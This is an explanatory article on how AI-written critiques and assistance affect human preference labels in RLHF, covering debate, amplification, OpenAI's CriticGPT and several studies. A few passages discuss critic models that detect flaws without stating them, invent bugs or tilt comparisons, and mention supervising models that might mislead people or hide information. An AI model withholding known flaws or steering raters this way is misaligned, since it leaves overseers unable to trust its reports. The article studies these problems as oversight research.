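# How AI-written critiques and explanations change human preference labels

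## What is a preference label, and how can an AI assist the person who gives it?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged to be better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect many of these labels and train their models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, the people developers pay or recruit to give the labels, can compare two short answers quickly, but long or technical responses are much harder to compare. A developer can therefore show raters assistance, which is material an AI model has written to help them judge, such as a critique of one response. A label from a rater who saw assistance is an assisted label. If the assistance changes the choice the rater would otherwise have made, the result is a flip.

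### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a city publishes a 90-page report on its home-insulation programme. The headline finding is that heating bills fell by a fifth. On page 71, the evaluators add that the winter was unusually mild, so they cannot tell how much of the saving came from the insulation. A developer has a language model write two summaries of the report for the city council. Summary A is fluent and well organised but omits the caveat about the winter. Summary B is plainer and a little stiff, but complete.

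A rater then compares the two responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says raters usually do this by marking a point on a scale. A five-point scale, for instance, runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, with no midpoint for a tie, but still reduced the mark to a choice of A or B before training. Whatever the scale, the label only records how the two responses compare, and both may be poor.

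A rater in a hurry may well choose summary A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. Lambert adds other known habits, such as preferring longer responses and certain formatting, and judging a response by its opening. The unassisted label is therefore not a gold standard, and a flip away from it may be a correction or a new mistake.

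The developer next fits a reward model to many such labels. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that its output is a single number, a score for how good a response to a given prompt is. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A over B. rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when A's score is higher by 1, and 0.88 when it is higher by 2. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should test a reward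 model on comparisons held back from training, and should not read its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the data more probable. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. If the rater chose A and the model had given A a probability of 0.27, the penalty is 1.31. With a probability of 0.73, it would be 0.31. The adjustment to the score gap is proportional to one minus that probability, so a label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that confirms them.

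Flipped labels change the scores a reward model learns. In the insulation case, if 100 raters compare the two summaries, 70 choose A, and the reward model has only this pair to fit, the best-fitting score gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85 in favour of A. If a critique then flips 30 of those 70 labels, the split becomes 40 to 60 and the gap becomes 0.41 in favour of B. Real datasets cover many prompts, and the reward model has to find features that explain the choices across all of them, so consistent influence on raters in one direction matters more than occasional errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a single score fitted to many people's comparisons depends on whom the developer sampled and how the fitting combined their choices, so it does not recover a neutral "human preference".

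In the last step, the language model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If the labels favoured summaries like A, the model tends to learn to write fluent summaries that leave out caveats. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs. This method, called direct preference optimization, also makes the model more likely to write the kind of response the labels favour.

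RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert sees preference training as mainly for the rest, which he describes as style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. This division greatly affects how an AI can help the person giving the label.

### What the assistant can show the rater

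Assistance differs mostly in how much of the judging it leaves to the rater. The table applies six kinds to the insulation case.

| Kind of assistance | What the rater sees | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Critique of one response | "Summary A omits the warning on page 71 about the mild winter." | Open page 71 and decide how much the omission matters |
| Summary of the source | A one-page digest of the 90 pages | Compare A and B with the digest, and hope that the digest is complete |
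| Quoted evidence | The sentences from page 71, without comment | Notice that nothing in A corresponds to them |
| Explanation with a verdict | A paragraph of reasoning that ends "Summary B is better" | Check the reasoning, or accept its conclusion |
| Arguments for each side | One text in favour of A's clarity, another in favour of B's completeness | Weigh the two texts |
| Pre-filled label | A form with the box "B better" already ticked | Confirm the tick or move it |

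A critique is the narrowest of these forms of assistance, and often the easiest to test. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this immediately because the story ends by naming Minecraft. But when a rater compares two summaries and sees a critique only of summary A, they learn nothing new about the faults of B, so the choice of which summary to criticise can by itself bias the label. A digest of the source carries a different risk. If the assistant leaves out the same caveat that summary A does, summary A will look complete.

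Experimenters can cleanly separate quoted evidence from an explanation with a verdict, which is the assistant's own stated judgment. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for checking single sentences of AI output. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and ends with a rating and a confidence figure. The experimenters could show raters some of these parts and withhold others. Raters judged factual accuracy, with a correct answer for every sentence, and did not choose between responses.

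Pre-filling labels requires a model that can compare two responses. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompted a language model to explain which of two summaries was better and then give a probability for each. The order of the summaries affected the model's choice, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these labels without human raters. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of a baseline model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. A developer could also show the model's labels to raters as suggestions. A person would then sign off on each label, but the developer would need to know how often raters had judged the pair themselves instead of just accepting the suggestion.

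### Where the idea came from

Three proposals from 2018, two from OpenAI and one from DeepMind, described ways to use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. They were general plans for training AI systems, and their experiments did not test raters' preferences.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. Developers first train an assistant on a narrow task that people can evaluate, then use it to help people evaluate a harder task, and repeat the process with progressively harder tasks. Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants extract the plot, check the grammar, summarise character development and assess how well the prose flows, and the user relies on their work to judge the novel. The researchers wrote that it was an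 open question whether small errors by an early assistant would lead to larger ones further up the chain.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into parts, gives the parts to copies of a model and combines their answers. The model then trains on the combined answer, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. To compare two public transport designs, for example, a person would have the copies estimate costs, look for risks and forecast use, and would then weigh the results. The experiments used five artificial computing problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. They show that the training loop can work, but not whether people can split up real questions well.

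*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models debate before a human judge. In one example, the models are asked for the best holiday destination, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a point the judge can settle. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers treated as a hypothesis to test. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that classified handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater, each committed in advance to an answer, took turns choosing them. Every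 image had a correct label, so this experiment also measured accuracy.

This kind of assistance relies on the assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They support it with an example from computer science, where finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Saunders and colleagues apply the same idea to critiques, noting that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. In the insulation case, a rater without help has to compare all 90 pages with summary A to find what is missing, while a rater with the critique can turn straight to page 71. OpenAI researchers tested this assumption in flaw-finding experiments in 2022 and 2024.

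Leike and colleagues note that the asymmetry fails for yes-or-no questions, where producing an answer takes no effort but checking it may require all the work, and that it returns when the answer comes with an explanation. A bare verdict on two summaries is this kind of answer. "Summary B is better" is no easier to verify than the original comparison was, so the asymmetry does not help a rater check a pre-filled label, though it helps a great deal with a critique that cites a page number. The asymmetry also applies only to flaws that somebody has stated. A rater who confirms one accurate criticism of summary A has learned nothing about faults that the critic model, the model that wrote the critique, did not mention.

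### Facts and taste

Anyone can check the omission on page 71 by comparing the page with the summary, and the answer does not depend on who looks. A critique such as "summary B is stiff" cannot be checked against the source. The rater can only judge it by their own reaction to the prose, and reading the critique may make the prose seem stiffer to them than it did before. If the rater then agrees with the critique, neither they nor an experimenter can easily tell whether they checked it or were persuaded by it.

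The 2018 proposals acknowledge this to varying degrees. Christiano and colleagues note that combining the answers about the transport designs requires value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. Irving and colleagues grant that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks.

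Facts can still inform a preference. The holiday debate concerns a matter of taste, but each objection in it is about passports, which the traveller can look up. The insulation summaries also involve both fact and taste. A rater can check that summary A omits the caveat, but it is a judgment that completeness should outweigh readability for a city council. Instructions that tell raters to put completeness first can settle part of that judgment in advance. An AI assistant can offer the least proof on the judgments that instructions leave open, and according to Lambert, these are also much of what preference training is for.

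### Three ways a label can go wrong

Jain and colleagues borrow an idea from earlier research on automation, that people should match their trust in a system to what it can do. Over-reliance means trusting the system more than that, and under-reliance means trusting it less. Anchoring can occur with or without either.

- **Over-reliance** means following the assistant when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than without it. A rater who would have noticed the missing caveat reads the verdict "summary A is accurate and complete" and chooses A.
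- **Under-reliance** means not following the assistant when it is right. The critique correctly points to page 71, the rater dismisses it as nitpicking, and the label goes to A.
- **Anchoring** is a pull of the final judgment towards a starting point that the rater was given. The form opens at "A slightly better", and a rater who would have marked "B much better" on a blank form moves the mark only as far as a tie.

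Anchoring may not show up in the training data. If the same rater had moved the mark to "B slightly better", a developer who keeps only the choice between A and B would have recorded the same label as with a blank form.

The first two terms also apply only when somebody knows the right answer. An experimenter knows the right answer about the caveat and can count the raters who followed a false verdict. When raters disagree only about whether B's strengths outweigh its stiffness, the experimenter can count the labels that flipped but has no independent way to tell whether any of those flips show over-reliance.

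## Do AI-written critiques help raters find flaws they would have missed?

To count the flaws that raters miss, an experimenter needs to know what the flaws are, and one way to know is to put errors into responses on purpose. OpenAI researchers did this with summaries in 2022 and with computer code in 2024. In both experiments, raters who saw AI-written critiques reported more problems than raters who worked alone. Several later studies, with harder material or other kinds of help, found small gains or none. Nearly all of this work measures flaw-finding or the accuracy of answers, not which of two responses raters would prefer.

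### Summaries with a planted flaw

Saunders and colleagues had raters review summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The texts were stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Each text came with three summaries. A language model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Six raters who had not seen the text reviewed one summary each, so every summary had one rater with AI-written critiques and one without.

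The raters had to write as many different critiques as they could, with no time limit. Those with help saw up to eight critiques from the model that had written the first summary, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it.

Assisted raters listed about 50% more critiques than unassisted raters. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one fault in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted raters. These counts could be misleading, because a rater who reads eight critiques may accept some bad ones. The experimenters therefore asked the people who had planted the flaws to check which raters had found them and to judge whether the other critiques were valid.

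| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Critiques per summary that were both valid and novel | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with AI-written critiques and 27% of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the difference is about two and a half times its own standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in novel critiques is smaller than its standard error and could easily be noise.

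The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but the assisted lists were longer, so they also contained more invalid critiques. If the shares in the table apply to the full lists, invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The people who judged validity knew the planted flaw, but they had no independent standard for judging the other critiques.

Minor critiques and complaints that a summary had left something out increased the most, but major and critical critiques also increased. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Assisted raters adopted about as many critiques as unassisted raters wrote in total. Since the total rose by half, assisted raters must have written only about half as many of their own. Some of the adopted critiques probably described flaws they would have found anyway. The experiment therefore shows that raters can recognise a flaw once it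 is described to them, but not that critiques make them search more thoroughly.

The task was also fairly easy, since evaluating a summary takes a person only about ten minutes, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). Saunders and colleagues had trained the critic model on critiques by the same pool of raters, so it may have helped partly by reminding raters of faults their colleagues would have noticed. The researchers first tried a task in which raters compared responses, but found it harder to work with. Assisted raters did give the summaries lower scores, but such scores are not the same as preference labels.

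### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic model can only help a rater with flaws that it states. Saunders and colleagues tested how much a model leaves out by comparing three abilities: writing a summary (generating), estimating whether a summary contains a flaw without saying what it is (discriminating), and stating the flaw (critiquing). They trained one model on all three tasks, so a weaker critic model could not explain any difference between the abilities.

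To put the abilities on one scale, they had the model write two summaries for the same question and tested different ways of choosing between them:

- For generating, they took the first summary as it came.
- For discriminating, they took the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw.
- For critiquing, the model criticised both summaries, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the fault was, and the summary with the less severe fault won.

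They then measured how often the chosen summary beat the first one, counting a tie as half a win. Always choosing the first summary gives a win rate of 0.5, because it ties with itself. With two summaries, a perfect chooser would keep the first summary half the time, for a tie, and replace it with a better one the other half, for a win. This gives a win rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. With N summaries, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N).

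On the summaries, choosing by discrimination gave better results than choosing by critique, and the gap did not shrink as the models got larger. Discriminating also did better on a logic puzzle that required finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. Critiquing did better than discriminating on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions.

When a model is better at discriminating than at critiquing, some of its information about flaws never reaches the rater. In the insulation example, a model might give summary A a high probability of containing a flaw but write a critique only about the summary's tone. The rater would then think about the tone and never open page 71. Showing the rater the probability would not help much, since it is as hard to check as a verdict without reasons. OpenAI considered this gap particularly important for supervising models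 that might try to mislead people or hide information.

A gap does not prove that the model found a specific flaw and failed to mention it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might instead rely on a writer's style, having learned that this writer often makes mistakes.

Later evidence from code also complicates the comparison. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained discriminators to tell whether a program contained a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critic models still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to find out what a model can detect, and left the gap itself to future work.

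### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues built their critic model, CriticGPT, from GPT-4 to review Python code that ChatGPT had written in answer to users' requests. To start the training, raters edited the code to add subtle bugs. In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate lists. The rater changed one line so that it created several references to the same list, which meant a change made through one reference would appear in all of them. The rater also wrote the comment a careful reviewer would have made about the bug.

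To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the researchers asked raters to run an existing critic on the edited code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this strictly, but the check made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The same rater then compared four critiques of the code, three by models and one made from the rater's own comments. The rater scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and how good it was overall. The rater also answered questions about nitpicks, which are complaints too trivial to matter, and what the researchers call hallucinated bugs, which do not exist.

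Two raters agreed more often about critiques when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect the less consistent ratings were the reason.

The researchers then used the ratings for RLHF, largely as OpenAI had done for ChatGPT. They trained a reward model to predict how raters would rank critiques, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

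The last step was a search, carried out each time CriticGPT reviewed a program. Its critiques consist of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search procedure forces the model to begin with a quotation, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces a further quotation from each of those two and repeats the process, for four rounds in all. The first round produces 4 critiques and each later round 8, which makes 28. From these, the procedure chooses the critique with the highest value of:

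reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two quoted passages scores 1.0 and a critique with five scores 0.7. With a length bonus of 0.05 per passage, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the shorter critique wins. With a bonus of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, so the longer one wins. A developer can therefore make critiques longer or shorter by changing the bonus, without retraining the model. The settings McAleese and colleagues tested produced critiques with between two and five quoted passages on average.

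A longer critique is more likely to mention a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. The researchers compare this to the trade-off between recall, the share of real bugs that a critic reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. They did not know which balance would produce the best labels. Testing this would have required collecting labels and training a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

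*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication that a critique's precision and recall both matter, though it reversed the roles. Trained experts critiqued AI-written video captions, which a model then revised. When the researchers varied the quality of the critiques, precision, recall and constructiveness all affected how well models trained on them performed.

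### What raters and CriticGPT achieved together

McAleese and colleagues evaluated the critiques on two sets of programs, one with planted bugs and one with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had reported. The natural bugs were less severe on average and easier to find, since one person had already found them.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than unassisted raters did, and so did ChatGPT when prompted for a critique. The raters reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up. The researchers thought the raters caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and then because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and the bugs were difficult. They considered these raters representative of the people who label data for ChatGPT,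 but acknowledged that some people could surely do better than the models.

In the assisted condition, raters opened a form that already contained CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

On both sets, assisted raters wrote substantially more complete critiques than unassisted raters, missing fewer clear and severe problems, but their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The raters contributed mainly by removing bad comments, so assisted critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unassisted raters. On the natural bugs, assisted raters balanced completeness and accuracy better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

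One of CriticGPT's reviews shows why raters need to filter its comments. A user had asked for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT caught a real security hole, since files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for anything else. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstated the severity of its other complaints. They also print a review of encryption code in which at least one comment describes an invented bug.

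A rater who knows Python well can dismiss the complaint about reading in a few seconds. An invented problem in an unfamiliar encryption library takes much longer to rule out, and the rater may accept it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's announcement of CriticGPT, reports that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems like these.

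### What the "60 percent" measures

In the same announcement, OpenAI claims that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Further down, it says more precisely that a second rater preferred the assisted person's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time, so the figure doesn't measure how many bugs they found.

In McAleese and colleagues' study, raters preferred critiques written with AI help to those written without it 60.4% of the time on natural bugs, compared with the 50% expected if the help had made no difference. Raters compared critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They were told to favour critiques that were accurate, complete and concise and that avoided nitpicks, so the result combines several qualities.

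The researchers give a range of 58.0% to 62.8% at a 69% confidence level. At the more usual 95% level, the range would be roughly 56% to 65%, so the advantage is probably real but moderate. It corresponds to a score gap of about 0.42 in the Bradley-Terry formula. The raters were choosing between two critiques of the same response, so their choices were not preference labels. The result also does not mean that assisted raters found 60% more bugs or were right 60% of the time.

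On the same measure, critiques by CriticGPT alone were preferred to those by unassisted raters 62.8% of the time. The ranges for the two results overlap, so we can't conclude that adding a person to CriticGPT made its critiques better liked overall. The reason to combine them is that the combination invented fewer problems.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that raters who catch more bugs give better labels, and that better labels produce a better model. They did not test this by training a model on assisted labels. They also warn that AI critics could remove some human biases and introduce new ones.

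### Harder tasks and newer models

The gain has not appeared in every later or harder test, and most of these tests differ too much from OpenAI's to show how well a current critic model would do in the same experiment.

McAleese and colleagues also gave raters pairs of solutions to difficult programming-competition problems, where one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution did not help them significantly, even on the hardest pairs. This task is closer to preference labelling than the rest of the researchers' work because raters choose between two responses, but it measures accuracy. The researchers suspect the critiques didn't help because they had needed many attempts to get a correct solution from ChatGPT but had sampled only one critique per solution. They also used an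 early critic without the search step, so the result is stronger evidence about that critic than about critiques in general.

Professional reviewers gained little from an ordinary chatbot's critique. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 short programs, and 29 developers reviewed them with or without a GPT-4 review to start from. The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers found a median of 50% whether they worked alone or started from GPT-4's review.

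If assisted developers had searched as carefully as those working alone, and if they and GPT-4 had missed issues independently, together they would have found about 71% of the planted issues (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). People and models probably tend to miss the same difficult issues, so the realistic figure is lower, but it should still be above 50%. Tufano and colleagues' explanation is that assisted developers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had commented on and found hardly any other planted issues. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

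Assisted developers did report more issues overall, 11.8 per review compared with 7.7. On average, they kept 7.1 of the 8.8 issues GPT-4 raised. But two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional issues as less severe than the planted ones, which resembles the rise in minor critiques in the 2022 experiment. GPT-4's help did not save time either.

The study included only 72 reviews, so it could have missed a real effect. Its estimate is consistent with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling a developer's odds of finding a planted issue. The result was clearer in a third condition, where developers received a review that listed every planted issue and were led to believe that an AI had written it. They usually reported all of the issues. The developers readily accepted correct critiques, so the problem in the ordinary condition was that GPT-4 missed issues and the developers then failed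 to look for them.

Critiques are most interesting when the AI is better at the task than the rater. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 raters mathematics and English exam questions that the AI answered more accurately than the raters did. The researchers measured whether each rater ended up with the right answer.

On the mathematics questions, raters working alone were right 43.75% of the time, and the larger AI model was right 63.28% of the time. Raters reached 68.75% after reading two of the model's answers, and 70.31% when they also saw two AI critiques of those answers. Wen and colleagues regard this as promising because the raters did better than the AI. But most of the improvement came from reading the answers. Judging by the percentages, each test had 64 questions, so raters got only one more right with the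 critiques. In the other three combinations of test and model, they got two more, five more and two fewer right with the critiques.

The researchers had also removed every question that the AI always or never answered correctly. On the remaining questions, two AI answers could disagree, which gives a rater an obvious place to look. This kind of help would probably be less useful on a question where the AI makes the same mistake every time.

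The largest recent study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tested forms of AI help other than critiques. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as checking facts, detecting deception and spotting unsafe plans. One assistant offered three possible answers with reasons. Another divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

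Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the possible answers and 64.5% with the divided task. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the possible answers and 84.9% with the divided task, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Assisted raters also corrected the AI's errors less often. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of the difference. Their results still give reason to doubt that newer models automatically make better assistants. Jain and colleagues cite a review which found that people have more difficulty adding value when the AI alone already outperforms them.

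Recent AI reviewers can be very good at finding flaws on their own. *PRISM* (2026) compares systems that review scientific papers, and the most thorough one reported 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. It also reported more of the minor flaws. Every system invented some flaws, all of them minor. If that holds elsewhere, a rater could give more weight to a critic's serious complaints than to its small ones. *PRISM* did not test whether people find more flaws after reading such a review.

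Reports from companies suggest that bad comments remain a problem in practice. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), expert developers read AI reviews of ten pieces of the company's code and objected to comments that were wrong, irrelevant or too long. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that gave them an AI review at the start to one that answered questions on demand, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show how many flaws they found with the tool.

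Some newer work on critics has a different aim. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes critics as a way for models to improve their own outputs and for developers to automate supervision. A critic that helps another model revise its code does not have to convince a person or be easy for a person to check, so success at that task does not show that it would help a rater.

Planted flaws are also an imperfect measure, because they may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. Before the researchers added the search step, CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and its critiques could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's on natural bugs. The problem may be greater when an AI also plants the flaws. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used language models to put errors into scientific papers, and a manual check of a sample found that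 82.5% were genuine. But a model may mostly plant the kinds of error that other models notice easily, and a critic's score would then overstate how well it finds the errors that matter most to human experts.

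## Do critiques change which response a rater prefers?

A rater who learns of a flaw from a critique may still give the same label. The rater may consider the flaw trivial, or may think less of the response but still prefer it to the other one. Few experiments have measured whether critiques change which response a rater prefers.

In the flaw-finding experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters who saw AI-written critiques found fault with more of the model's own summaries and gave them lower scores. The average was 4.9 with critiques and 5.6 without, on a scale where 7 means a perfect answer. Both groups were asked to look for faults, so the search alone doesn't explain the gap. The correct scores weren't known, so the lower average isn't evidence that critiques made the ratings more accurate.

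A lower score for one summary also doesn't show which of two summaries a rater would choose. If critiques lower both scores by 0.7 points, the order stays the same. Suppose a rater gives summary A of the insulation report a 6 and summary B a 5. Learning about the missing caveat might bring A down to 5.5, and the rater would still choose A. If A fell to 4.5, the rater would choose B, and the label would change. If a second critique then brought B down to 4, the rater would choose A again.

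### The comparison experiment OpenAI abandoned

Before settling on flaw-finding as their measure, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped a single rater choose more accurately when comparing responses. No answer key existed, so they treated the judgment of five unassisted raters as correct.

Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while the slight improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise. Raters compared responses faster with assistance, although assistance had not sped them up when they wrote critiques. The researchers stopped because they needed much more effort and labelling to see any effect. They describe the experiment in two short paragraphs of an appendix and give no figures.

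The result may be weak mainly because of the critic model used. In a separate test, raters judged its critiques substantially less helpful than those written by people. A current model might do better. The standard the researchers used also makes the result hard to interpret.

A panel of five raters will probably outvote one who misreads a sentence, but it does not correct for flaws that most raters miss, which are the flaws critiques are supposed to reveal. In the main experiment, raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. If everyone who misses the flaw prefers the flawed summary because it reads better, and raters miss it independently, at least three of five unassisted raters would notice it only about 13% of the time. The panel would then choose the wrong summary in 87% of comparisons. Scored against the panel's choices, measured accuracy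 would be 67% for raters working alone and 54% for raters with critiques. Critiques would appear to lower accuracy by about 13 points when they had actually raised it by 18.

That assumption is pessimistic. If the raters who miss the flaw choose at random instead, the panel is right 74% of the time. Critiques would then raise a single rater's true accuracy by nine points, but the gain measured against the panel's choices would be only about four points. Using a panel as the standard can therefore understate the effect by about half, even when the panel is usually right.

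McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that raters had called flawless. Most of these examples were not about code. A study that treated the original ratings as correct would count a rater who accepted CriticGPT's corrections as wrong.

The panel might also have made human-written critiques look better than they were. If the critique writers came from the same pool as the panel, their critiques would have shown each rater what people like the panel tend to notice, and that alone could raise agreement with the panel. A panel of experts with plenty of time, or a planted flaw, would be a fairer standard for factual errors.

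A panel's judgment carries more weight on matters of taste, because preference labels are supposed to record what people prefer. The developer still has to decide whether to record people's preferences at first sight, which are all that five unassisted raters can provide, or their preferences once they know about page 71.

### How a critique can tilt a comparison

An accurate critique can still make a label worse. Suppose summary B of the insulation report gives the wrong cost for the programme, a more serious error than A's missing caveat. A rater who sees only a critique of A checks page 71, confirms the critique and chooses B. Without the critique, the rater might have missed both problems and chosen A, the better summary, for its fluency.

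Some critic models write a critique even when a response has no flaws. Saunders and colleagues made theirs critique even perfect summaries, and used a separate estimate of whether a summary had flaws to decide when to request a critique. A rater who sees a critique of only one response may take its presence as a sign that the response is flawed.

Raters also listed more faults when they saw more critiques. In an early flaw-finding test by the same researchers, raters listed 0.74 faults per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. The researchers didn't test pairs in which one response had more critiques than the other, but a rater who saw eight critiques of response A and four of response B would probably list more faults in A, even if the two were equally good.

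Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends showing critiques to raters but acknowledges that raters may not be able to tell whether a critique is accurate. It suggests having a second AI criticise the critique, which leads to debate. This would help with false criticisms of one response, but errors in the other would stay hidden unless one of the models also had to examine it.

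Critiques of both responses can still skew the comparison if one response's faults are easier to put into words. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asked a chatbot whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Two replies made the same four points. Reply A ended by asking whether these points resembled what the user had seen in a movie, while reply B had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user preferred A, and so did all three raters who judged the pair without help.

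Three other raters saw AI-written reasons for choosing each reply, including the objection that A's question about a movie came out of nowhere. All three chose B. Three more raters also chose B after an assistant broke the task into small questions and answered them. One of the answers stated that A contained an invented or irrelevant reference. The raters did not see the earlier conversation, in which the movie may well have come up, so it would be unfair to call their choice a reasoning error. But "this movie is never mentioned" is an easy complaint to make and check, and it is much harder to explain what is wrong with a bland introduction. Saunders and colleagues make a similar point: someone may know how to smile for a photograph but struggle to explain why another smile looks false.

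Critiques of minor faults can also outnumber or outrank critiques of serious ones. In one randomly drawn sample that Saunders and colleagues published, a summary of measures against the coronavirus claims that Los Angeles was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from infection hotspots. One of the model's eight critiques notes that this claim is not in the article. Five others are about irrelevant material, in slightly different words. The model's own estimate of helpfulness, which set the order of critiques in the main experiment, ranks one of these five above the critique of the factual error. Another summary received five critiques, all about the misspelling of "principles".

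A rater who compares two responses by counting critiques can prefer the worse one. A response with one grave error and one critique describing it will look better than a response with a spelling mistake and five critiques. The researchers suspected that their model's estimates of how helpful a critique was favoured nitpicks over severe faults. In a test without human raters, they used these estimates to choose between an honest and a misleading summary, treating the one with the more convincing critique as worse. This always worked less well than using the model's direct estimate of whether each summary was flawed.

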